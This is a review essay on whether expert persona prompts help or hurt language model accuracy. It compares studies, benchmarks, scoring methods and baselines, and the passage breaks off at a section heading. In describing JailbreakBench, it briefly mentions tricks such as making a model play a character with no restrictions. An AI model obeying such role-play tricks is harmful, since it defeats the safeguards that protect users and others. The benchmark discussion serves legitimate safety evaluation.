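# When expert persona prompts help or hurt language models

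## Expert persona prompts and the tests used to judge them

An expert persona prompt tells a language model that it is a specialist in some field ("You are a world-class physicist") before giving it a task. The companies that sell the models recommend the technique. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's guide advises developers to assign a role, Anthropic's documentation has a template that casts the model as an expert tax analyst, and OpenAI's materials suggest a world-class Python developer. The idea is that a model imitates the text it learned from, and text by physicists about physics tends to be right, so prompting the model to sound like a physicist should make it right more often.

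Researchers disagree on whether expert personas help or hurt. Basil and colleagues tested them on six models and two hard multiple-choice exams and found no reliable change in accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent with a persona only about five tokens long. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, ran eight models on tasks from real chat logs. Adding the persona gave most models' answers more expert depth, but it reduced how often each of the eight models obeyed explicit constraints, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

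Some of this conflict is real, and some arises because studies use "performance" to mean different things, such as exam accuracy or a grader's opinion of an essay. Hu and colleagues argue that the type of task determines whether a persona helps. To judge that claim or its rivals, readers need to know what the tests score highly and which score is subtracted from which to measure a persona's effect.

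### What the prompt contains

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A chat assistant does the same with text laid out as a conversation. Whoever deploys the assistant can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. A persona usually goes there, though a user can also type one into a message. Many models have a default system prompt that applies when nobody supplies another. The default for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024 that recurs in this literature, gives the model's name and maker and says it is a helpful assistant, which is technically a weak persona.

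Personas vary considerably in length, and Hu and colleagues used three lengths of each one. Their shortest mathematician prompt is just "You are a mathematician." The longest, about 150 tokens, describes a rigorous mathematician who puts correctness above everything. It also lists fields of expertise from algebra to differential equations and tells the model to double-check each operation and watch for sign errors and neglected boundary conditions. These instructions are advice on how to do the task, which a user could give without a persona, so comparing the short and long versions does not separate the effect of the claimed identity from the effect of the advice.

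An expert persona is assigned for a task that has its own standard of success, so a model playing a cardiologist can be bland as long as the treatment guideline is sound. Character personas, such as Sherlock Holmes, are graded on fidelity to the character. Demographic personas, such as a retired farmer or a woman of thirty, serve mostly to imitate how different groups of people might answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Details unrelated to expertise can still affect an expert persona's results. In *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), models were given names and favourite colours, which have no bearing on competence, and in the worst cases their scores fell by almost 30 points.

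### What each stage of training supplies

Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Knowing about enzymes makes it easier to predict a sentence about them, so the model picks up a great deal of factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was largely a product of this stage. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, recounts that GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few worked examples in the prompt, but that its output was unreliable.

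Instruction tuning came next. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. ChatGPT made the result available to the public in November 2022. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same order, with pretraining followed by "post-training", which aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to the company's written values.

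According to Hu and colleagues, pretraining supplies memorised facts, classification and basic reasoning, while instruction tuning supplies tone, format, refusal of harmful requests and alignment with human preferences. The ability to take on a persona belongs with tone and format. Some of their results support this account. They tested two models that DeepSeek had made by training Llama and Qwen models further on reasoning transcripts, and these refused almost none of the harmful requests, with or without a persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in the further training, which suggests that training after pretraining can both add and remove refusal.

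The results for knowledge are less clear. In these experiments, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, while DeepSeek's model from the same Llama family scored 53.1 per cent, even though DeepSeek had not redone the pretraining. Either later training can damage knowledge, or the MMLU score depends on more than knowledge.

With that reservation, the two categories are useful. A task is alignment-dependent if its score depends mainly on behaviour learned in instruction tuning. For example, a model drafting a polite email that asks a supervisor for comments on a quarterly report has almost nothing to recall, and it scores well by including a subject line, a suitable tone and specific questions. A task is knowledge-retrieval if its score depends mainly on recalling what the model learned in pretraining, such as picking out which of four biological processes cannot produce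 recombinant DNA. Both definitions need the word "mainly" because a task can depend on both kinds of learning. Even the biology question requires the model to understand that it should choose a letter.

### The tests

| Test | Contents | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects | The correct letter |
| MMLU-Pro | Over 12,000 harder questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options | The correct letter |
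| GPQA Diamond | 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The correct letter |
| MT-Bench | 80 open tasks in eight categories, each with a follow-up | A grade from 1 to 10 |
| HarmBench, JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, some in disguise | Refusal |

Hu and colleagues' claim that expert personas can hurt performance is based on MMLU, a test that now leaves the leading models little room to improve. Kaliaperumal reports that the best score rose from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8 for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the estimated 89.8 for human experts. By 2026 several models had passed 90, and developers had begun to leave the test out of their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes this omission for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94.0 per cent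 on a version of MMLU in 42 languages.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and are near the highest anyone has observed. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks are saturated. MMLU-Pro, built as a harder successor to MMLU, is also saturated. Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new releases, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 92.38 per cent (*MMLU Pro*, 2026). GPQA Diamond was harder from the start. People with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65 per cent, and skilled outsiders with free use of the web score 34 per cent.

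Saturation biases any persona experiment against finding a benefit, because a model that already scores 92 can gain at most 8 points but lose up to 92. The models behind Hu and colleagues' MMLU results have 7 or 8 billion parameters, apart from one larger mixture model, and the instruction-tuned ones date from 2024. Their scores have room to rise or fall, but they are very different from the models people now use.

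Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers usually have another language model, called an LLM judge, grade them. On MT-Bench, the judge gives each response a single grade from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. The score for a category is the average over only ten questions, with two turns each. For Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues report that the reasoning score rose by 0.40, from 7.30 to 7.70, but each figure has a margin of nearly half a point. They also cite the finding that GPT-4 agrees with human graders more than 80 per cent of the time, but they used Qwen3-32B as their judge.

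LLM judges have a known tendency to give longer answers higher grades. This matters for personas because detailed role prompts make answers longer, as Xiao and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues ran into the problem when they had models rate their own answers one at a time. For Mistral-7B, the answer written under the mathematician persona won 68 of 100 comparisons, yet the same persona lowered the model's MT-Bench mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. Hu and colleagues switched to showing the judge both answers side by side, twice, in opposite orders, and counted a win for the persona only if it won both times. Their MT-Bench scores, however, still come from grading one answer at a time.

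Some evidence from outside persona research supports comparing transcripts in pairs. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges who compared two transcripts predicted models' performance on harder questions with a squared error of 0.26, versus 1.01 for judges who scored transcripts one at a time. The experiment compared different models, so its results apply only loosely to personas.

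Another remedy is to split the grade into parts. Xiao and colleagues asked for separate marks on six qualities, including accuracy, depth and clarity. Ji and colleagues used checklists of pass-or-fail items, and report that the gain in expert depth remains when they control for length.

In refusal tests, the right response is to decline. HarmBench collects requests about topics such as violence, crime and misinformation. JailbreakBench adds tricks for getting a model to ignore its training, such as a game in which it must play a character with no restrictions. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a judge answers yes or no to whether each response is a refusal, and the refusal rate is the percentage of yeses. By default, the judge is the model being tested. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so a refusal rate means little without a test on harmless requests, which catches over-refusal.

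### Scoring one question in two ways

There are two common ways to mark multiple-choice questions. The question about recombinant DNA, for example, has the options A (translation), B (conjugation), C (specialized transduction) and D (transformation). The answer is A, because translation makes proteins.

In log-likelihood scoring, the researcher gives the model the question and takes whichever of the four answer letters has the highest probability of being the next token. The model doesn't write anything. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a response, which is then searched for its final choice. Vals AI, for example, tells models to think step by step and finish with the words "The answer is (X)", and a short program looks for that pattern. The probabilities below are invented.

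| | A (correct) | B | C | D | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, no persona | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| First token, with persona | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Final letter after a written explanation, with persona | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Without the persona, A has the highest probability, so the model's answer is marked correct. With the persona, most of the probability moves to words that might begin an explanation, as one would expect from a model playing a biologist. The four letters together keep only 0.30, with D at 0.13 and A at 0.10, so log-likelihood scoring marks the answer wrong. If the same model writes its explanation first, it answers A nine times in ten. The persona doesn't change the information about translation in the model, but it makes the model miss the question under log-likelihood scoring and probably does no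 harm when the model explains first.

The disagreement can also go the other way, when a model favours the right letter at first but then reasons its way to a wrong one, or reasons correctly but ends on a sentence that the pattern search misses. Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond when a second model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by log-likelihood, while Basil and colleagues had their models answer each question 25 times in every condition.

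### What gets subtracted from what

The persona effect is the score with the persona minus the score without it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write it as

Advantage = M(expert, T) − M(∅, T)

where M is the measure of correctness, T is the task and ∅ stands for the absence of any persona. The drop from 71.6 to 68.0 is thus an effect of −3.6 points. The formula is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty is in ∅. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that several earlier papers had no such condition, which leaves their readers able to compare one persona with another but unable to tell whether any of them helped.

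Where the condition exists, it differs from study to study. Hu and colleagues leave the default system prompt in place and report an empty one separately. For Llama-3.1-8B that choice is worth 4.4 points on MMLU: 68.4 with the default, 64.0 without. A persona that brought this model to 66 would count as harmful against the default and helpful against the empty prompt. Their best-known safety result has the same wrinkle. They report that a "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench by 17.7 points, from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent, but 53.2 matches their figure for Qwen2.5-7B with an empty system prompt. With the default prompt the rate was 55.7, which makes the gain 15.2. (They used 79 requests, so two responses account for the whole discrepancy.)

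Basil and colleagues' baseline prompt included the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." They therefore measured how much a claim of expertise adds when the model has already been told it is very intelligent. The baseline is stronger still in commercial products. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests with no system prompt and to 99.53 per cent with the one it uses on claude.ai, while over-refusal rose from 0 to 0.34 per cent. Adding a safety persona to the production prompt could raise the harmless response rate on that test by at most half a percentage point.

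Comparing an expert persona with a random one, assigned without regard to the question, separates the effect of expertise from the effect of extra text. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7 per cent with no persona, 69.0 with a persona matched to the subject and 66.9 on average across all twelve personas in the set. The matched persona scored 2.7 points below no persona but 2.1 above the average persona, so whether it appears to help or hurt depends on which comparison a paper reports.

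An overall effect near zero may hide larger changes in opposite directions. When Xiao and colleagues added a plain "you are an expert" instruction, the average grade on a five-point scale fell only from 4.390 to 4.373, but depth rose by 0.185 and clarity fell by 0.180.

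## The view that expert personas improve performance

The argument for expert personas is based on the training data, which contains answers to the same kinds of questions from specialists, students and people who were guessing. A question with no persona could be followed by an answer from any of them, and naming a specialist in the prompt makes a specialist's answer more likely to follow.

A weighted average makes the argument more precise. If q is the question, c is the rest of the prompt and k is a kind of author, then

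P(correct | q, c) = Σₖ P(k | q, c) × P(correct | q, k)

The persona changes P(k | q, c), the weight the model gives to each kind of author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time and everyone else 50 per cent. A model that gives the two groups equal weight will be right 70 per cent of the time. If "You are a physicist" raises the weight on specialists to 0.9, the model will be right 86 per cent of the time without having learned any new physics.

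*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that models infer hidden variables of this sort from their prompts. It also mentions an early use of the idea by the researchers who built TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They tried to get more truthful answers by writing scenarios around a fictional "Professor Smith".

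By the same arithmetic, a persona cannot help with a question that specialists in the training text never answered, and it adds little if instruction tuning has already taught the model to answer as a careful specialist would. If the weight on specialists is 0.95 by default and the persona raises it to 0.99, accuracy rises from 88 to 89.6 per cent. If the argument is right, gains should be large in models with careless default answers and shrink as developers improve the defaults. The best-known gains do come from 2023, mostly from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT.

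### Matched experts against mismatched ones

Salewski and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU. With each question, they gave the model the words "If you were a", followed by a persona and a request to choose an answer. For a question on high-school computer science, the persona could be an expert in that subject, in another technical subject, or in a remote one such as world religions. They used ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model built on Meta's LLaMA, and repeated the Vicuna runs with six wordings of the prompt.

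The results fit the argument. In all four of MMLU's broad fields, the persona of an expert in the exact subject scored highest, followed by experts in neighbouring subjects and then experts from other fields. The pattern did not hold in subjects where the model was close to guessing, such as high-school macroeconomics for Vicuna. This also fits the argument, since a persona cannot bring out knowledge that the model lacks.

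In another experiment, the models described species of birds and makes of car, and an image classifier matched photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's descriptions, the classifier was roughly twice as accurate when the persona suited the subject (an ornithologist for birds, a car mechanic for cars) as when it didn't. The persona's age had an even larger effect. For cars, accuracy was about 4 per cent with a two-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9 per cent with a twenty-year-old's.

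So personas can change how much of its knowledge a model uses, and a bad one can hide most of it. But this study can't show whether a good persona beats having none, because its "neutral" condition on MMLU was itself a set of personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. With ChatGPT, these did about as well as the experts in neighbouring subjects. A review by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, which also found that 15 of 21 papers had tested only OpenAI's models, lists the study among those without a no-persona control. The missing control matters because Hu and colleagues' matched persona beat the average persona on MMLU but still did worse than no persona.

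### A tailored expert for every question

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did include a no-persona condition. In its method, GPT-3.5 first reads three instructions, each paired with a paragraph describing the ideal person to answer it, and writes a similar paragraph for a new instruction. It then answers the new instruction with that paragraph in its prompt. The researchers deleted openings such as "As a physicist" from the answers because they would have revealed the persona.

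Xu and colleagues applied the method to 52,000 instructions. For 500 of these, chosen at random, they had GPT-4 compare the expert and ordinary answers in shuffled order. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer 48.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 23 per cent. They then trained a small open model on the expert answers. GPT-4 graded it at about 96 per cent of ChatGPT's level on 80 questions, though they said this figure needed more rigorous validation.

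The 48.5 per cent may not reflect a benefit of expertise. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108, and the extra length alone may have swayed the judge, though Xu and colleagues took it as a possible sign of thoroughness. Answers averaged only 109 words under a generic instruction to answer as an expert in the field, so the added length came with the tailored paragraph.

The other problem is that that paragraph can come close to outlining the answer. For the instruction "Describe the structure of an atom", GPT-3.5 wrote about a physicist who could explain protons, neutrons and electrons, the nucleus, the electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer ended with the forces that hold the atom together, which the ordinary answer had left out. A user could get much the same result by asking for a section on forces, without mentioning a physicist.

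Xu and colleagues evaluated answers using GPT-4's preference ratings, without checking them against an answer key. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the technique on a set of reasoning tests with answer keys. The average improvement was 1 per cent, which could easily be chance (p = .21). This doesn't contradict the original preference result, because it measures accuracy instead. But it is evidence against the claim, which many people had inferred from that result, that expert prompts improve accuracy. By then, documentation for language models was recommending them for that purpose.

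### Role-play and step-by-step reasoning

Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported much larger gains in accuracy. Their prompt is a short conversation. The researcher writes a message telling the model that it is, for example, an excellent maths teacher and that the user is one of its students. The researcher then collects several replies from the model and keeps the one that takes up the role most fully. The message and the chosen reply go before every test question, so that the model appears to have already accepted the role.

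They tried this on a mid-2023 version of ChatGPT with twelve reasoning tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on seven of them. The third column is for prompts that add "Let's think step by step" to the question and assign no role.

| Test | No role | Step by step | Role-play | Does the model reason unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | No |
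| Tracking a flipped coin | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | No |
| Tracking swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | No |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | Yes |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | Yes |

Role-play raised accuracy on ten of the twelve tests. On the other two, the model already scored above 97 per cent, and the change was 0.3 points or less.

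Kong and colleagues describe the role as an implicit trigger for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In their example from the last-letters test, the model with no role was given the names Williams, Reza, Ashton and Lillian and immediately answered "saznln". In the role of a teacher, it wrote down the last letter of each name in turn and reached the correct answer, "sann".

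Most of the gain fits this explanation. Role-play added 41 points on average on the three tests where ChatGPT did not reason unless prompted to, compared with about 3 on the other nine. The plain step-by-step instruction, which makes no claim of expertise, also did better than role-play on two of those three tests. In the coin test, the role was a coin that always knows which way up it is, which is not really an expert persona.

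On the other nine tests, where the model was already writing out its reasoning, the step-by-step instruction lowered average accuracy by about a point, while role-play raised it. One SVAMP problem mentions 21 packages of gum and 45 of candy, with nine pieces in each, and asks only for the number of pieces of candy. With no role and with the step-by-step instruction, the model also counted the gum and answered 594. In the role of the teacher, it correctly answered 405. So the role may improve the reasoning as well as start it.

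But little of that improvement depends on the role being a mathematical one. Kong and colleagues tried eight roles on AQuA. The maths teacher scored 63.8 per cent and the mathematician 60.2, while the police officer and the farmer each scored 59.8, well above the 53.5 for no role. The mathematician and the farmer differed by only one of AQuA's 254 questions, and by 0.1 points on SVAMP. The prompts for the farmer, the police officer and the mathematician all describe somebody competent ("experienced", "responsible") who is ready to help. Prompts describing incompetence lowered scores, with a "math rookie" getting 45.3 on AQuA. This supports a version of the weighted average in which the weights depend on how careful an author is and very little on the author's field.

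The exact wording also mattered a lot. The single line "You are a math teacher" scored 57.1 on AQuA, so more than half of the gain came from the elaborations. Ending the model's reply with "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" added 2.4 points. On the last-letters test, replacing the model's reply with generic offers of help cut accuracy from 84.2 to between 69.4 and 75.6, even when the generic reply was longer. Kong and colleagues conclude that deeper immersion in the role improves performance. They may also have found a lucky wording, since they compared several versions of the role prompt but only one no-role prompt, the bare question.

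Taking the most common of several sampled answers gives part of the same gain without a persona. When Kong and colleagues did this with ten answers per question, role-play's lead over no role on AQuA fell from 10.3 points to 7.1. Its lead over the step-by-step instruction on last letters fell from 31 points to 3.4.

Role-play gains also appear in models not made by OpenAI, but they are far smaller. With Llama-2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-33B, the effect of role-play ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7. On the last-letters test, Llama gained 7 points and Vicuna gained 3, compared with 60 for ChatGPT.

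*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) offers new support for this view. It reports that roles improve reasoning across tasks and model sizes, and that accuracy falls if the prompt replaces "expert" with "amateur" or omits the word. Letting the model choose its own role often worked better for commonsense questions and reading comprehension. The study also addresses whether any of these findings hold for models trained to reason without being told to. If a role helps mainly by starting the reasoning, it should help these models little. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the model adjusts the amount of thinking to the question.

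### Several experts on one question

Some advocates recommend using several expert personas rather than one. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, suggests answering a medical question from the viewpoints of a clinician, a medical researcher and a public health expert, and says that combining these viewpoints improves factual accuracy and reduces bias.

*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) has the best evidence that expert personas improve performance. In its method, the model names three experts suited to the question, describes each in a sentence and answers as each of them. It then lists the points most of the experts agree on, settles the points they disagree on, keeps any useful point that only one of them made, and merges the results. Finally, it chooses the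 best of the merged answer and the three originals. The procedure comes from the Nominal Group Technique, a method for making committee decisions.

The researchers tested it on TruthfulQA with a 2023 version of ChatGPT and with Mistral-7B, an open model. A fine-tuned ChatGPT judged whether each answer was true.

| Prompt | ChatGPT, % true | Mistral-7B, % true |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68.05 | 76.00 |
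| No persona, told to reason step by step and be truthful | 77.60 | 82.74 |
| One expert (the ExpertPrompting method) | 80.66 | 80.34 |
| Three answers with no persona, merged | 78.38 | 80.19 |
| Three answers from one expert, merged | 80.54 | 79.32 |
| One answer from each of three experts, merged | 89.35 | 87.15 |

The controls separate the sources of the improvement. For ChatGPT, merging three answers with no persona accounts for about 10 of the 21 points, and having three different experts write them accounts for the other 11. For Mistral, the split is about 4 and 7. Three answers from the same expert were no better than one, so the benefit seems to come more from the experts' differences than from their expertise. The benefit also peaked at a small number of experts, and with ten, ChatGPT's score dropped to 84.82.

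A single expert persona raised ChatGPT's score by more than 12 points over no persona, but by only 3 points over a plain request to reason and be truthful. With Mistral, the plain request did better than the expert persona.

One of the paper's examples suggests why a single expert persona can fail. Asked about a superstition, a "superstition expert" and a "folklore historian" both answered that the event brings bad luck, and only an "animal behaviorist" said that it has no effect. Folklorists often write about what people believe, so a model imitating one may repeat the belief. The persona made expert text more likely, as expected from the argument about training data, but the answer was false.

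Do and colleagues also tested single experts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, but there the expert scored below no persona in 18 of 20 comparisons. On ARC, a set of school science questions, ChatGPT fell from 68.51 to 34.56 per cent and Mistral from 56.91 to 22.61. Do and colleagues infer that one expert is insufficient and that models struggle to act as distinguished experts. But Mistral's 22.61 is slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and a model that kept any of its knowledge should beat that. Some answers may not have been in a format that the scoring accepted. With three experts, ChatGPT's score rose to 71.84, below the 79.86 it reached with a step-by-step instruction and no persona.

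The combined answers also won on usefulness and informativeness, as judged by ChatGPT, but Mistral's combined answers were three times as long as its single-expert answers. When the researchers asked for 170-token answers from every method, the single expert was slightly ahead on informativeness, while the three experts kept their lead on usefulness.

### What developers promise

AI companies still advise developers to assign roles, but they now promise less in their main guides. Anthropic's older page, *System prompts*, called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and listed "enhanced accuracy" first among its benefits, ahead of tone and focus. That claim lasted through several generations of models. It appears in a Chinese version of the page, *透過系統提示為 Claude 賦予角色*, alongside sample code for Claude Opus 4.6. In the current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable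 5.2, Anthropic says only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone for your use case", though it does promise better accuracy from including a few worked examples in the prompt.

The older page supported its claim with an example in which Claude reviewed a software licence that capped damages at $500. Without a role, Claude summarised the terms and called the agreement standard. When told to act as general counsel of a large technology company, it advised against signing, which is clearly more useful to the buyer. However, in the second prompt Claude was also told that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion, so the role was not the only change.

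OpenAI's advice is mostly about style and responsibilities. Its *Prompt engineering* recommends opening with an "Identity" section that sets out the assistant's purpose, communication style and goals, and advises developers to define the agent's role for coding. Its sample prompt for a "world class web developer" also tells the model to write a grading rubric, apply it to its own work and start again if the work falls short, so any benefit could come from those steps rather than the role. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported that OpenAI had returned role definitions to the top of its recommended prompt structure after people had dismissed them as outdated.

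Google's *Prompt design strategies* lists a persona as an optional part of a prompt, defines it as who or what the model is acting as, and gives a maths tutor as the example. *Gemini API*, a tutorial for programmers hosted outside Google's documentation, still makes the stronger claim that a role can "increase the accuracy of answers" as well as set their style.

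## The view that expert personas do not reliably change factual accuracy

Researchers can easily check whether a role makes a model more accurate by using questions with an answer key. They have done this on a large scale at least four times since 2023, each time with a no-persona baseline. One group first reported a large benefit and later reversed its conclusion. The other three found little or no average effect. The researchers argue that a user who adds an expert persona has no good reason to expect more correct answers, though none of them claim that personas never matter.

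### A search through 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *Is "A Helpful Assistant" the Best Role for Large Language Models?*, compiled 162 roles, of which 112 are occupations, from geneticist to shoemaker, and 50 are relationships such as friend, tutor or mother. They gave three open models 2,457 questions from MMLU, each after a line such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer". They reported that adding a role improved performance by at least 20 per cent over the question alone, and that roles from work, school and social life did better than occupations.

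In 2024 Zheng and colleagues published a revision of that study, and this time no role did significantly better than a prompt without one. The revision's title ends "Personas in System Prompts Do Not Improve Performances of Large Language Models". They kept the 162 roles, used 2,410 MMLU questions and replaced most of the models, ending up with nine open ones from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

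The newer models probably explain part of the reversal. Two of the original three, Llama-2-7B and an OPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters, don't appear in the revision. The original comparison may also have been uneven. In the 2023 appendix, the role prompt for Flan-T5 has a slot for the answer options and the no-role prompt doesn't. That could just be loose notation, but a model that has to choose an option number without seeing the options will do badly with or without a role.

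Roles also make less difference to newer models. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy on each question from one role to another. For Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, it was nearly the same whatever the role. It varied more for Flan-T5, which dates from 2022.

The design limits what the study can show about expert personas. Most of the 162 roles are not experts in anything MMLU tests, so the finding that no role performs better overall is weaker than a finding that matched experts don't perform better on their own subjects. The 2023 version tested this on the older models and found no significant difference between occupations that matched the question's field and those that didn't. Zheng and colleagues also told the models to reply with only the option number, so a role couldn't help by getting the model to reason first, which is how roles produced most of their gains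 in Kong and colleagues' experiments with ChatGPT. The no-role condition for Qwen2.5 had no system message, so the model's default one, which mentions a helpful assistant, probably applied.

A role that has no effect on average could still help with a particular question, so Zheng and colleagues tried to match roles to questions. When they used the answer key to choose the best role for each question, accuracy rose significantly. In the 2023 version, they also trained a classifier on 70 per cent of the questions to predict in advance which roles would work. It was right 33 per cent of the time for Flan-T5 and 20 per cent for Llama 2, against about 1 per cent or less for guessing, but the roles it picked still performed poorly. Asking Llama 2 to pick its own role gave inconsistent results. In the revised version, the predicted roles did little better than roles picked at random.

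The after-the-fact figure overstates how much accuracy a selector could gain by choosing the best role for each question. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses independently under each of ten roles. The chance that at least one guess is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent. A model's answers under different roles are far from independent, but with 162 roles to choose from, some of the "best role" gain must be luck of this kind. No selector could recover that part of the gain, because nothing about a role predicts which guess will be lucky.

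### What a persona should change and what it should leave alone

Luz de Araujo and colleagues began by asking what a persona ought to do. They settled on three requirements and gave each a measure. The first measure is the expertise advantage, the formula from the opening section. With p standing for any persona, the other two are:

Robustness = the lowest value of M(p, T) − M(∅, T) among personas p with irrelevant attributes

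Fidelity = τ(expected order, observed order)

The expertise advantage should be zero or more, since telling a model it is good at maths should not make it worse at maths. Robustness should be exactly zero, because a name or a favourite colour is irrelevant to the answer. Fidelity, which applies to personas with a natural ranking, such as levels of education, should be positive. The symbol τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, an uneducated person, a high-school leaver and a graduate make three pairs. If the graduate scores highest but the high-school leaver scores lowest, two pairs are in order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

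The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. Fourteen tasks were subjects from MMLU-Pro, seven were branches of competition mathematics, and the rest covered school arithmetic, common falsehoods and logic. The models wrote out their answers, and a pattern search found the final choice. Some expert personas were fixed for the whole task ("You are an expert in biology"). Gemma-2-27B generated the others for each question, at three levels of specialisation. For a problem about two colliding carts, the personas might be experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions.

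Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, and many of those tasks showed no significant change. The fixed expert personas significantly raised scores on only 7 to 33 per cent of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B was the most responsive model. Experts at the middle level of specialisation helped it on 37 per cent of tasks and never significantly hurt it. At the other end, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22 per cent of tasks when it played the most specialised experts, twice as many as it gained on.

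Across all models and tasks, the two more specialised kinds of expert produced small but significant gains, while the gains from broad and fixed experts were too small to distinguish from zero. Each step up in specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points, and each step up in education about 0.7. Each step closer to the question's field added only 0.2, so moving from an unrelated field to exactly the right one would add about 0.4. This small effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that the persona directs the model to text by the right kind of specialist. If it does, either that text is barely more accurate than other text or the model was already drawing on it.

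Accuracy on some individual tasks changed much more than the averages. For the fixed experts, the significant changes ranged from a loss of 34.1 points to a gain of 17.3. A loss that large seems more likely to come from a change in how the model writes its answers than from missing knowledge. The effects were somewhat consistent by subject. Expert personas helped or made no difference in history for all nine models, and they hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering.

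Names and favourite colours caused more problems than expertise did. The researchers gave models one of twelve names, from Alexander to Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. These details significantly changed accuracy on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, usually lowering it. Larger models were no more robust than small ones.

The robustness measure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it takes the worst of several personas. If names had no effect and the researchers tested each one separately at the usual 5 per cent level, the worst of twelve would look significantly harmful by chance up to a quarter of the time. But 59 per cent is well above that, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues still found a significant drop when they averaged over all the names and colours. So an elaborate persona with a name and a life story carries a risk that a plain "You are an expert in biology"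 does not.

They also tried three prompts to reduce the effect of irrelevant persona details. The first told the model that irrelevant attributes should not affect its answers. The second had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in the persona, and the third combined the two. These prompts lowered the scores of smaller models. With the two models of 70 billion parameters or more, they made names and colours less harmful and preserved any advantage from the expert personas. Users can also avoid the harm from a name by leaving it out of the prompt.

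All nine models date from 2024, and every task has a single checkable answer.

### Twenty-five tries at each question

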